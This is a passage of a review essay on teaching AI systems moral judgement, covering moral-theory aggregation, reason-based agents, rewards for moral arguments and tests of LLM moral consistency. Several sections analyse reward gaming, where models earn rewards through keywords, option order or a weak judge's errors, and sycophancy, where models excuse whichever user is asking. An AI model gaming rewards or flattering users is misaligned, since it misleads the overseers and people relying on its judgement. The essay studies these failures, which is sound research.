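The weights matter when one perspective disagrees with the other four. Suppose four perspectives assign a belief of 0.99 to action A, the fifth assigns 0.99 to action B, and all five assign 0.01 to a third action. Each of the four is at distance zero from the other three and distance d from the fifth, so its average distance is d/4. The fifth's average distance is d. The resulting credibilities are 4/17 for each of the four and 1/17 for the fifth. Because d cancels, the fifth would also get 1/17 if it disagreed only mildly.

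In this example, the average belief in B is 0.058, and raising it to the fifth power reduces it to about one in a million. Equal weights would have left about one in a thousand. Discounting an outlier this heavily makes sense for sensors, because a thermometer whose reading differs from four others is probably broken. But a moral theory that conflicts with four others may be the only one that takes account of a broken promise, and the method doesn't let the designer set a credence to give that theory more weight.

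The entropy term also gives less weight to theories with firm views. With natural logarithms, a perspective that spreads its belief evenly over four actions gets a factor of 4, while one that puts all its belief in a single action gets a factor of 1. A theory that is always indifferent has no effect under variance voting, but in AMULED it can count for more than a theory that rates one of the actions as gravely wrong.

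AMULED avoids the problem of units because every perspective distributes exactly one unit of belief. But belief in an action is a different quantity from its choice-worthiness. A belief of 0.6 can mean that one route is slightly kinder or that it probably saves a life, and the learner receives the same reward in both cases.

### Keeping the duties separate

A designer can also keep the theories separate. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give each theory its own representation of the situation, so that utilitarianism can use numbers while deontology uses duties. Their planner applies hypothetical retrospection, which evaluates a decision by how it would look in hindsight under each possible outcome. They demonstrate the approach on the choice of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

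In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) builds moral reasons into the structure of a learning agent. She objects that a moral reward assumes consequentialism, because it reduces right and wrong to the value of outcomes. It also settles conflicts between duties implicitly, through the relative size of the reward values.

Her agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may be in its way, and people sometimes fall into the water. The agent learns rules that link a fact to a duty:

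- somebody is in the water → rescue them
- somebody is on the bridge → don't push them off

At each step, the agent lists the facts, finds the rules that apply, and checks whether one action can satisfy all of them. If no action can, the higher-priority rule overrides the other. If the agent has learned no priority, it picks one of the conflicting rules at random. When the duty is to achieve something, such as a rescue, a network trained for that purpose takes control. When the duty is to avoid something, a filter removes the forbidden actions and the delivery policy chooses from the rest.

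The agent learns its rules from feedback on individual cases. When it neglects a duty, a moral judge tells it which duty it neglected and which fact created that duty. The agent adds the rule linking the two if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had acted on. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, and the agent learned from its feedback to put rescue first.

In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package. At least one person fell into the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. Its two duties conflicted in 44 cases, and each time it pushed somebody off the bridge. Those pushes followed from the priority it had been taught, so anyone who objects to them knows which rule to change. With a summed reward, the same pushes could have come from the chosen weights, poor training or a flaw in the reward, and finding out which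 would take further experiments.

The architecture still uses numerical rewards within each duty. Dargasz trained the rescue network with a reward for getting everyone out of the water as quickly as possible, so it saved the nearest person first, while the judge expected it to save whoever had fallen in first. Such a mismatch can arise within each duty even if the duties are ranked correctly.

### What one number leaves out

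Averaging can hide a conflict between theories. Suppose two equally weighted theories both assign a belief of 0.5 to each of two actions. If one theory instead assigned 0.9 to the first action and the other assigned 0.1, the average for that action would still be 0.5, and the agent would receive the same reward. The choice hardly matters in the first case, but the second is a serious conflict in which a cautious designer might want the agent to stop and ask.

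Combining duties into a single number also discards the duty that was overridden. A doctor who breaks a patient's confidence to protect somebody else may still owe the patient a warning or an explanation. An agent cannot learn this from a reward that nets the two duties against each other, unless the designer adds a separate reward for it. A reason-based agent keeps a record of the overridden rule, so another rule could refer to it.

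A fixed ranking, however, doesn't account for amounts. An agent that always puts rescue above not pushing will push somebody off the bridge even if waiting one step would make the rescue only slightly less likely to succeed. Expected choice-worthiness handles that case easily if somebody can justify the units. Dargasz's rules could handle it only if the judge taught the agent that the odds can change the priority.

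The two approaches can be combined to some extent. AMULED already calculates how far the five perspectives diverge but uses the result only to set weights. A designer could also record the divergence alongside the reward and send the cases where it is largest to a person. The agent would then train on the combined reward only where the perspectives roughly agree.

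## Does rewarding moral argument improve moral judgement?

Dubey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reason from five moral perspectives, but their learner received only a number for each move. That number is the same whether the learner made the move for a good reason or by accident. In a dilemma with two options, a model that guesses will pick the rewarded one half the time. The models that Tennant and colleagues trained had partly learned to print a particular action name, which earned them the same reward as cooperating on principle.

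Some researchers reward a model's written reasons as well as its choices. Reasons contain more information than a choice between two options, so they could distinguish between rules that give the same answer in every training case. A principle can also apply to cases the model hasn't seen, unlike a memorised answer. And people who disagree about a verdict may still agree on what a good argument should consider. *MoReBench* relies on this kind of agreement. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios that allow more than one defensible conclusion, with over 23,000 expert criteria for assessing the reasoning. Rewarding reasons is difficult, however, because a program must judge whether they are good.

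### Rewarding a theory's choices and its vocabulary

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a language model to follow a chosen moral theory. They took 680 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist, and a virtue ethicist, who judges an action by what it would show about a person's character. This produced 2,040 written arguments, each ending in a choice that was used as a label. "The utilitarian answer" therefore means the answer Claude gave when told to reason as a utilitarian.

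In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, but the answer under the other two theories is not to. All three theories led to the same answer in most scenarios, so An and Du kept only the 171 where the answers differed. They trained on 119 of these and tested on 50 others.

The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned the answer format from some of the written arguments. An and Du then trained it with GRPO, four answers per scenario, in a separate run for each theory. The reward had two parts:

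- for the choice, 3 points for the theory's action, −1 for the other action, and −3 if the answer was unclear
- for the reasons, 0.3 points for each word from the theory's list that appeared in the reasoning, up to 2 points

The test prompt didn't mention any theory.

| Score on unseen scenarios | Before training | Utilitarian run | Deontological run | Virtue run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 | 0.265 | 0.207 |
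| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.657 | 0.207 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.586 |

*Scores for the best version of the model in each run.*

The utilitarian run improved throughout, while the deontological run peaked halfway and then declined. In the virtue ethics run, the untrained model scored higher than any trained version. An and Du think further training was ineffective because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but that doesn't explain why training lowered the score.

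These scores look like percentages of choices, but they come from a formula that exaggerates differences:

score for a theory = exp(match ÷ τ) ÷ sum of the same term over all three theories

Here "match" is the share of the theory's preferred actions that the model chose. The article doesn't give the value of τ. At τ = 1 no score could exceed 0.58, so An and Du must have used a much smaller value. At τ = 0.1, for example, the untrained model's scores of 0.586 and 0.207 would mean a gap in match of about 10 percentage points, or five of the 50 scenarios. The utilitarian run's lead over deontology would be about 42 points, which is still a large shift. An and Du also picked the best version in each run by its score on the test scenarios, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

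### Can vocabulary alone earn the reward?

The program detects a theory's reasoning by checking only whether words associated with that theory appear. The project page for *MoralReason* gives "utility", "duty" and "virtue" as examples. This means "duty is irrelevant here" counts as much as an argument from duty, and a response with seven listed words gets the full 2 points even if it makes no argument.

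An and Du capped the reward for listed words so that it couldn't make up for a wrong choice. A wrong choice with every listed word earns 1 point, while a right choice with none earns 3. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so if all four make the same choice, only the listed words separate their rewards. If all four choose the rewarded action and contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 listed words, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer with two an advantage of about +1.4 and the answer with none about −1.4. These advantages are larger than the +1 and −1 in a group with two right choices, two wrong ones and no listed words.

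Such unanimous groups become more common as training succeeds. A model that picks the rewarded action half the time gives four matching choices in one group out of eight. If it picks that action 90 per cent of the time, about two groups out of three are unanimous, and the model learns only vocabulary from them.

We can't tell whether the keyword reward helped, because An and Du report no run without it. They also tested only choices, so the gains on unseen scenarios could have come entirely from the reward for choices.

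The model could also have used the order of the options. The counts and correlations that An and Du report imply that utilitarianism and deontology disagree in about 154 of the 680 scenarios, and that the utilitarian action is listed second in about 132 of those. A model that had only learned to choose the second option would therefore look strongly utilitarian. An and Du describe the imbalance between the two options as a useful learning signal and don't mention shuffling them. In the three examples they print, the second option is to kill, shoot or help someone die, so the model may well have responded to the content instead. Testing it with the options swapped would show whether it relied on order or content.

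### Checking arguments against a list of criteria

A reward based on the whole argument should be harder to earn with a few words. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train models on MoReBench. A small language model trained on GPT-5's verdicts judged which of the experts' criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria met minus the weighted share of undesirable ones met.

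Qwen2.5-7B's score on everyday dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with GRPO and to 0.67 with DAPO, a later variant. On questions that required a named moral theory, it rose from 0.45 to 0.76 with DAPO. But Zhang and colleagues measured progress with the same kind of criteria they used for the reward. The gains therefore show that a model can learn to satisfy the checklist, not whether its verdicts improved. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 only 69 per cent of the time on the questions about theories, compared with 87 per cent on everyday dilemmas, so the model had more judging errors to exploit on the theory questions.

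### A tournament that the model judges itself

For this reason, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind used separate tests in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded a model for good arguments, then measured its moral judgement on benchmarks not used in the reward. Their premise was that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, found 185 candidates and translated each into logical statements. A program called a solver then checked that a character could fulfil either duty alone but not both. For example, if a child is starving and there is no legal way to get food, one duty requires stealing bread and the other forbids it. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed this check.

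The solver checks only the translation of the novel into logic. The extraction prompt included an instruction to make the duties contradict each other where possible, so a careless translation could pass even if the character had a way out. The logic also can't represent one duty outweighing another, which is often central to a moral dilemma.

The researchers paired each dilemma with five theories (Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. They trained the 4B version of Gemma-4, which wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model, as its weights were updated, also judged the answers, comparing every pair in both orders for a total of 56 comparisons per prompt. Its instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument addresses likely objections.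 Only its overall preference counted towards the reward. If reversing the order changed the winner, the program recorded a tie.

To turn these results into a reward, the program estimates a strength s for each answer from a formula that allows for ties:

chance that answer i beats answer j = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(sᵢ) + ν × exp(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1. When ν is 2, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. The program then subtracted a penalty for answers longer than the group's average and compared each result with the average of the other seven. Training updated the model only on the visible answer, not on the thinking it wrote beforehand. The KL penalty used the original model as its reference.

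When a model judges its own arguments, flaws in its judgement can carry over into its writing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore tested the 4B model as a judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people and rated by ordinary readers. When it preferred the same argument whichever order the two were shown in, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time, close to the 31B model's 80.4 per cent. But it had no stable preference in a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the larger model.

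### Consistency without validity

A verdict is consistent if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. It is valid if it is right, or at least holds up when the person asking gives a one-sided account. A model that always excuses the person asking could get a perfect score on a test of option order and still give invalid verdicts.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured consistency on MoralChoice, including its 680 ambiguous scenarios, by swapping the two options. They measured validity with two other tests. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image too much. Using posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, it found that eight language models excused, on average, 42 per cent of the people a human consensus had blamed.

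ELEPHANT's measures include indirectness (softening advice), framing acceptance (going along with the user's description of the situation) and moral sycophancy. Researchers detect moral sycophancy by describing the same conflict from each side and checking whether the model excuses whichever person is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who got angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. Excusing both people isn't always a mistake, because sometimes nobody is at fault.

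*MORABLES* (2025) tests whether a model can match fables with their morals. Each fable has a reference answer, so scoring is easy, but interpreting a story is only part of deciding what someone ought to do.

| Measure (%) | Before training | After training | Four random examples, no training | Four chosen examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with option order, ambiguous cases | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
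| Indirectness | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Correct moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – | – |

*Higher is better only in the last row. There is no matching fable test for the examples.*

Training more than halved the number of times the model changed its verdict and made its advice much more direct. But the model still sided with both narrators in almost as many conflicts as before, and it accepted the user's framing more often. Its accuracy on the fables also fell slightly, a drop that is probably not due to the choice of fables (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 4.8 points).

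Slightly strengthening every preference the model already had, including the bad ones, would be enough to make it this much more consistent. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that leans towards one option will sometimes pick the other. If it picks its preferred option 92 per cent of the time whatever the order, two answers will differ in about 15 per cent of cases. At 97 per cent, they will differ in about 6 per cent.

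Moral sycophancy is partly a failure of consistency, since a model that blames whichever party isn't asking contradicts itself. Seen this way, training made the model more consistent when the order of the options changed, but not when the narrator changed. The model also became less consistent at judging human-written arguments. Its preference changed with their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent.

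The framing results are harder to interpret because each model scored its own replies. When the 31B model rescored the same replies, acceptance still rose, from 54.3 to 58.6 per cent, but these rates were very different from those in the original scores.

Four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model more consistent than training did, so it could apparently already give steady verdicts. Examples chosen to discourage sycophancy reduced it to 26.8 per cent, which training failed to do. But they raised the model's acceptance of the user's framing to 29 per cent, and the number of clear-cut scenarios it called impossible to resolve rose from 5 to 32 out of 587. With random examples, the model accepted the user's framing in four out of five posts.

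### Why "must" and "should" spread

To see what the model had learned from the reward, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared 101 features of its writing between its first and second pass through the training dilemmas. Words that express a position changed most. The use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, but only by about a quarter of that after adjusting for longer answers. "Because" and "though" became rarer, and "thus" became more common. For example, an early answer explained that a person has dignity because they can give themselves a moral law, while a later answer to the same prompt said what "we must" do to resolve the dilemma.

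Among the eight answers to a prompt, those with more "must" and "should" tended to earn a higher reward. No other feature that changed had a stronger positive association with reward. The features associated with higher reward were generally the ones that increased. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation that training selected for a firm writing style.

The style also appeared under all five theories. Kantian vocabulary even declined in answers to Kantian prompts, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand, whereas a keyword reward like An and Du's would have encouraged more of it. In another run, the researchers replaced the novels with dilemmas written by a model. Most of the same changes appeared at nearly full strength, so the style came from the reward rather than from nineteenth-century prose.

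It is less clear why the judge preferred this style. On the model's own answers, the judge's overall preference followed its verdict on whether an argument helps resolve the issue much more closely than its verdict on rhetoric. An answer that states a firm duty may look more like a resolution than one that lists considerations on both sides.

This could also explain why framing acceptance rose. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the prompt. If a user writes that a friend "betrayed" them, a cautious model might ask what happened, but a decisive one can take the betrayal as given. The researchers propose this explanation but have not tested whether the two tendencies grow together during training.

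A run in which training could shape the model's preliminary thinking didn't solve the problem. The model regained 2.1 points on the fables but accepted the user's framing in 5.8 per cent more of the posts than the main trained model did. Each version had only one run, so the small differences could be due to chance. The main pattern is more reliable, because in all three runs verdicts became steadier and sycophancy didn't fall.

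Other studies have found a similar gap without this kind of training. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas and found that reasoning made them more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but could move their choices further from human norms. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that ordinary alignment training teaches models to sound morally mature without the development that normally underlies such language in people. It calls this "moral ventriloquism".

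### An experiment to decide between the two readings

An and Du conclude that a model can internalise a moral theory and apply it to new cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that rewarding arguments can change how a model sounds without improving its judgement. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. An and Du measured agreement with an assigned theory, which a model could apply perfectly to a false description of events. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured resistance to false descriptions, but not whether the model chose the action its assigned theory recommends.

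To settle the question, researchers could train copies of one model in three ways: with a reward only for making the choice that fits the theory, with An and Du's keyword reward added, and with a judge's score for argument quality added. An and Du's study lacks the first version for comparison. Researchers would then test all three models on new dilemmas, each written in several forms, including one with the options swapped and one with only the narrator's attitude changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides templates for changing the attitude, which add a sentence such as "I feel justified in what I did" without altering the events.

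The most informative version of the test would change a fact that matters to the theory. For example, if the wounded soldier could never fight again, the utilitarian reason for killing him would disappear, so a model that has learned to weigh outcomes should now spare him.

| What the model learned | Options exchanged | Narrator's attitude changed | Decisive fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To apply the theory | Same verdict | Same verdict | New verdict |
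| To sound firm | Same verdict | May follow the narrator | May keep the old verdict |
| To pick a position | New verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |

An and Du's approach would have support if the models rewarded for reasons followed the decisive facts better than the model rewarded for choices alone. If those models only wrote more firmly or used more of the theory's words, the evidence would favour the other reading. Humans should set the correct answers for the altered cases, since reusing Claude's labels would test only agreement with Claude.

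### Arguments when something is at stake

Neither study tested choices with payoffs. The models chose between described actions or gave advice, and lost nothing by recommending the honourable course. Even a clear improvement in these tests would not show whether a model would act on its arguments in a social dilemma.

Suppose a model plays the four-player public goods game, and its reward is its own tokens plus An and Du's keyword reward. It can earn the extra 2 points by writing about duty whichever move it makes, and contributing still leaves it 6 tokens worse off. Its best policy is therefore to write about duty and keep the tokens. A judge of argument quality wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a model can also argue well for looking after itself. To change the choice, the reward for reasons has to favour reasons that lead to contributing, by enough to make up for the 6 lost tokens.

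Singh added a judge's score for moral reasoning to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also considered whether the reasoning supported the move. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the scores were almost constant, so they provided almost no training signal for changing its moves. Singh suggests that at this size the reward may select for moral language over moral behaviour, and that the gap between the two may narrow in larger models, where the scores varied more.

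## How stable and accurate are language models' moral judgements?

Singh used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score moral reasoning, and Wang used GPT-3.5 to score a broken vase. In both cases, the model's judgement served as the learner's standard of right conduct. Four different tests help show whether a model is suitable for this use, but researchers often treat them as one.

| Test | What the researcher compares | How a poor judge could still pass |
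|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Answers to the same case in different words | By giving the same verdict on everything |
| Agreement | The model's choices and people's choices | By repeating a common prejudice |
| Confidence | How firmly the model chooses and how evenly people divide | By matching the division among people who are mistaken |
| Results | What happens when others follow the judgements | By suiting one setting and failing in the next |

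None of these tests establishes that a verdict is right. The agreement test often uses the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) calls the survey a descriptive measure and warns developers against perpetuating harmful or parochial human preferences. A model that gives no weight to a pedestrian's social status, for example, can agree less with the survey and judge better.

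### The MoralChoice survey

Research on this question usually starts with MoralChoice, the dataset that supplied the dilemmas for An and Du's training. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset and tested 28 models on its 1,367 scenarios, each of which offers two possible actions. In the 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. GPT-4 drafted these, and the researchers kept the ones that at least two of three annotators found clear. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, there are reasons against both actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

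The researchers presented each scenario to the models in six forms, using three ways of asking the question and both orders of the two actions. They sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, then averaged the results over all six forms. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which equals 1 when the answers are split evenly between the two actions.

A model's answers can split evenly because they vary within each form of the question or because they change from one form to another. To separate these cases, the researchers also measured entropy within each form. They defined consistency as 1 minus the gap between the overall entropy and the average entropy within a form.

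| Model | Chooses action 1, forms 1–3 | Chooses action 1, forms 4–6 | Overall entropy | Entropy within a form | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swayed by the form | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Both models choose action 1 half the time overall. One is undecided, which might be a sensible response to a hard case, but the other confidently gives opposite answers.

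In the clear scenarios, most models chose the common-sense action. The exceptions often involved sport and games. For example, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball. Some of the smallest models looked uncertain even in clear cases. The answers of OpenAI's small models varied with the form of the question, while the small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain regardless of the form.

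In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, typically favored one answer by about 80 to 20. Answers from four of the commercial models correlated with one another at 0.75 or higher. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models similar leanings. If so, agreement between commercial models adds little evidence that a judgement is correct.

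MoralChoice is a good test of whether models' judgements stay the same when questions are reworded and, in its unambiguous half, whether they agree with human judgement. It can't fully test whether models are appropriately confident, because it doesn't give the share of people who would choose each action in the ambiguous scenarios. The researchers also recorded a likelihood of 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a version of a question, so some of the measured uncertainty could reflect refusals.

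### Newer models under rewording

All 28 of those models are now obsolete, but newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral preferences were untenable.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a claim that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian. The original prompt included the statement "You know the Trolley Problem" and the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers were refusals or evasions. When the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it, GPT-4o always said yes. It also said yes 99 per cent of the time when asked whether pulling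 the lever was morally permissible. That is a slightly different question, since people can think an act permissible without advising it.

The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini answered yes in at least 86 per cent of trials under every wording, so the reasoning models gave steadier answers here. This pattern didn't hold in the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley requires pushing a person off a bridge. o3-mini's approval of pushing ranged from 2 to 71 per cent, while GPT-4o never approved, making it the most stable of the four models there.

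The same version of GPT-4o also gave different answers on different dates. It answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent of the time nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. If a learner consulted such a model during a long training run, its moral standard could change partway through.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models using 20 moral dilemmas. A model that approves of an act should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?" If a model says no to both nearly every time, the cause could be a bias towards the word "no", a bias towards the position where that word is printed, or a bias against affirming anything. To separate these causes, Huang asked both questions with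 "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, and repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B.

| Model | Total yes–no effect | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull towards affirming, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

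*The largest possible effect is 1 in either direction. Negative values are pulls towards "no" or towards the option printed last. The Claude rows rest on incomplete sets of readable answers.*

Luna had the strongest tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed, but this appeared only with neutral labels. A researcher who only compared the two questions would rank Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. Newer models weren't generally less biased, and all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one detectable bias. Reasoning reduced the biases unevenly. Sonnet 4.5's total effect shrank by 0.70 when it reasoned at length, while Luna's total effect hardly changed, even though its tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

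These models nevertheless had fairly stable underlying opinions. When Huang asked them to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording, the ratings typically differed by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Results were similar when the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers and never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. A reward designer therefore has good reason to ask for a rating or a written decision, since yes-or-no answers are much less stable.

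### A preference for doing nothing

Changing the format won't correct a skewed opinion. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people in four studies. The first used 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the good of the group (for example, whether to save water in a drought). The 285 participants came from a representative sample of the United States, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

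In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias, and people have a weaker form of it.

In the collective action problems, the models looked more altruistic than people, but according to the figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference came from cases where altruism required no change. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that they hate but that helps others, and about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both kinds of problem. If the two kinds were equally common, the models would average about 75 per cent and people 50.

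This matters for a model judge in a public goods game, where doing nothing usually means free-riding. A model could score high on altruism in a survey and still only weakly endorse contributing. If the tokens instead started in the pot and players could withdraw them, the same model might condemn free-riding almost every time, even though the payoffs would be identical.

The second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found that most models also leaned towards answering "no". The third used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In that study, the gap between the two ways of asking averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

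The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had both biases, while the version without that tuning had neither. Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be good chatbots, though their evidence covers only one model family. Huang's results suggest that newer models don't all lean towards "no", since Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes".

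### Does confidence follow human disagreement?

Suppose 70 per cent of people would choose one action and 30 per cent the other. If a model always picks the majority's action, a learner gets no sign that people disagree. If it instead picks that action 70 per cent of the time, its choices reflect the disagreement, but they also reward the minority's action 30 per cent of the time. Ratings of each action could convey the disagreement without this noise.

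In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured how confident 32 open models were in their answers to Moral Machine dilemmas. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as age, number of lives and whether the car has to swerve. They made each model begin its answer with "Case" and recorded the probability p it gave to its preferred option, "1" or "2". Their confidence score is (2p − 1)², which is 0.04 at p = 0.6 and 0.64 at p = 0.9.

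People in the Moral Machine survey strongly preferred to save more lives but were almost evenly divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions. Confidence depended mainly on the model. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and Llama models about rather little. Since most models' confidence hardly changed with the question, it isn't a reliable guide to where people disagree.

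The researchers then disturbed the models with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections a model uses to relate words to each other. They measured how far each model's preferences were from people's as a single distance across the nine factors. With 10 per cent dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away, and one did not change. The distance for Llama 3.1 70B, which was already among the closest, fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

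Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues attribute the improvement from dropout to reduced overconfidence, but their measurements allow another explanation. The models' average uncertainty about a single dilemma barely changed, while the entropy of all the answers pooled together rose. This entropy is highest when a model picks "1" and "2" equally often. If the order of the options was random, dropout may have worked partly by weakening a bias toward one label, which would make judgements more stable without making the models better at identifying hard dilemmas.

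The researchers caution that dropout worsened agreement on some factors, such as age and species, and makes individual decisions more variable, which is undesirable when the stakes are high. They would prefer models to learn uncertainty from their training data. They also leave open whether a model should copy human preferences at all.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models can look well aligned with people when the right allocation of a scarce organ is clear, but differ sharply from them in contested cases. Harvard's Ash Center describes an experiment in which Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models reported feeling conflicted about ethical trade-offs and then chose decisively. Designers therefore can't measure a model's doubt by asking the model about it.

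### What high ratings for moral advice can establish

Maier told Dolan about a study in which people rated language models' moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Maier does not take these ratings to mean that the models' advice is sounder, and there are good reasons to agree with him.

A reader who rates one piece of advice sees the answer to only one wording of the question, so the ratings can't be used to detect contradictions between wordings. Half the readers might see a model advise someone to report a colleague, while the other half see it advise against reporting after a trivial change in wording. Both answers could be thoughtful and well written, and both groups could rate them above the ethicist's, even though at most one answer can be right.

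Readers may also be poor at weighing reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgements even without an argument, so its influence can't depend entirely on how good the argument is.

Developers tune chatbots towards answers that people rate highly, and the study of Llama 3.1 suggests that such tuning introduced the preference for inaction and for "no". High ratings afterwards show that the tuning achieved its aim, but it may also have produced these biases. This doesn't mean that the ethicist is right either. The ratings measure how persuasive the advice is, which is useful for evaluating a product but not for checking a reward.

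### Turning a model's judgements into a social norm

The remaining test is to examine what would happen if people acted on the models' judgements. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this for indirect reciprocity in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. In direct reciprocity, Ann helps Ben because Ben helped her. In indirect reciprocity, Ann helps Ben, Carl hears about it, and Carl later helps Ann because she has a good reputation. This allows cooperation between people who may never meet twice, but it depends on how onlookers assign reputations.

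The difficult judgements involve people who already have a bad reputation. If Ben is known for refusing to help others and Ann refuses to help him, an onlooker could call her selfish or say that Ben deserved it. In this model, a social norm is a rule that assigns the donor, here Ann, a new reputation based on what she did and the reputation of the person who needed help.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
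|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern-Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Pires and colleagues gave 43,200 short stories to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each story named two people, gave the model's earlier opinion of the one who needed help, and described whether the other had helped. The model had to answer "good" or "bad". The stories varied the names, the wording and the kind of help, such as money or food. A model's norm is its share of "good" answers in each of the four situations, so it can also lie between the pure types in the table.

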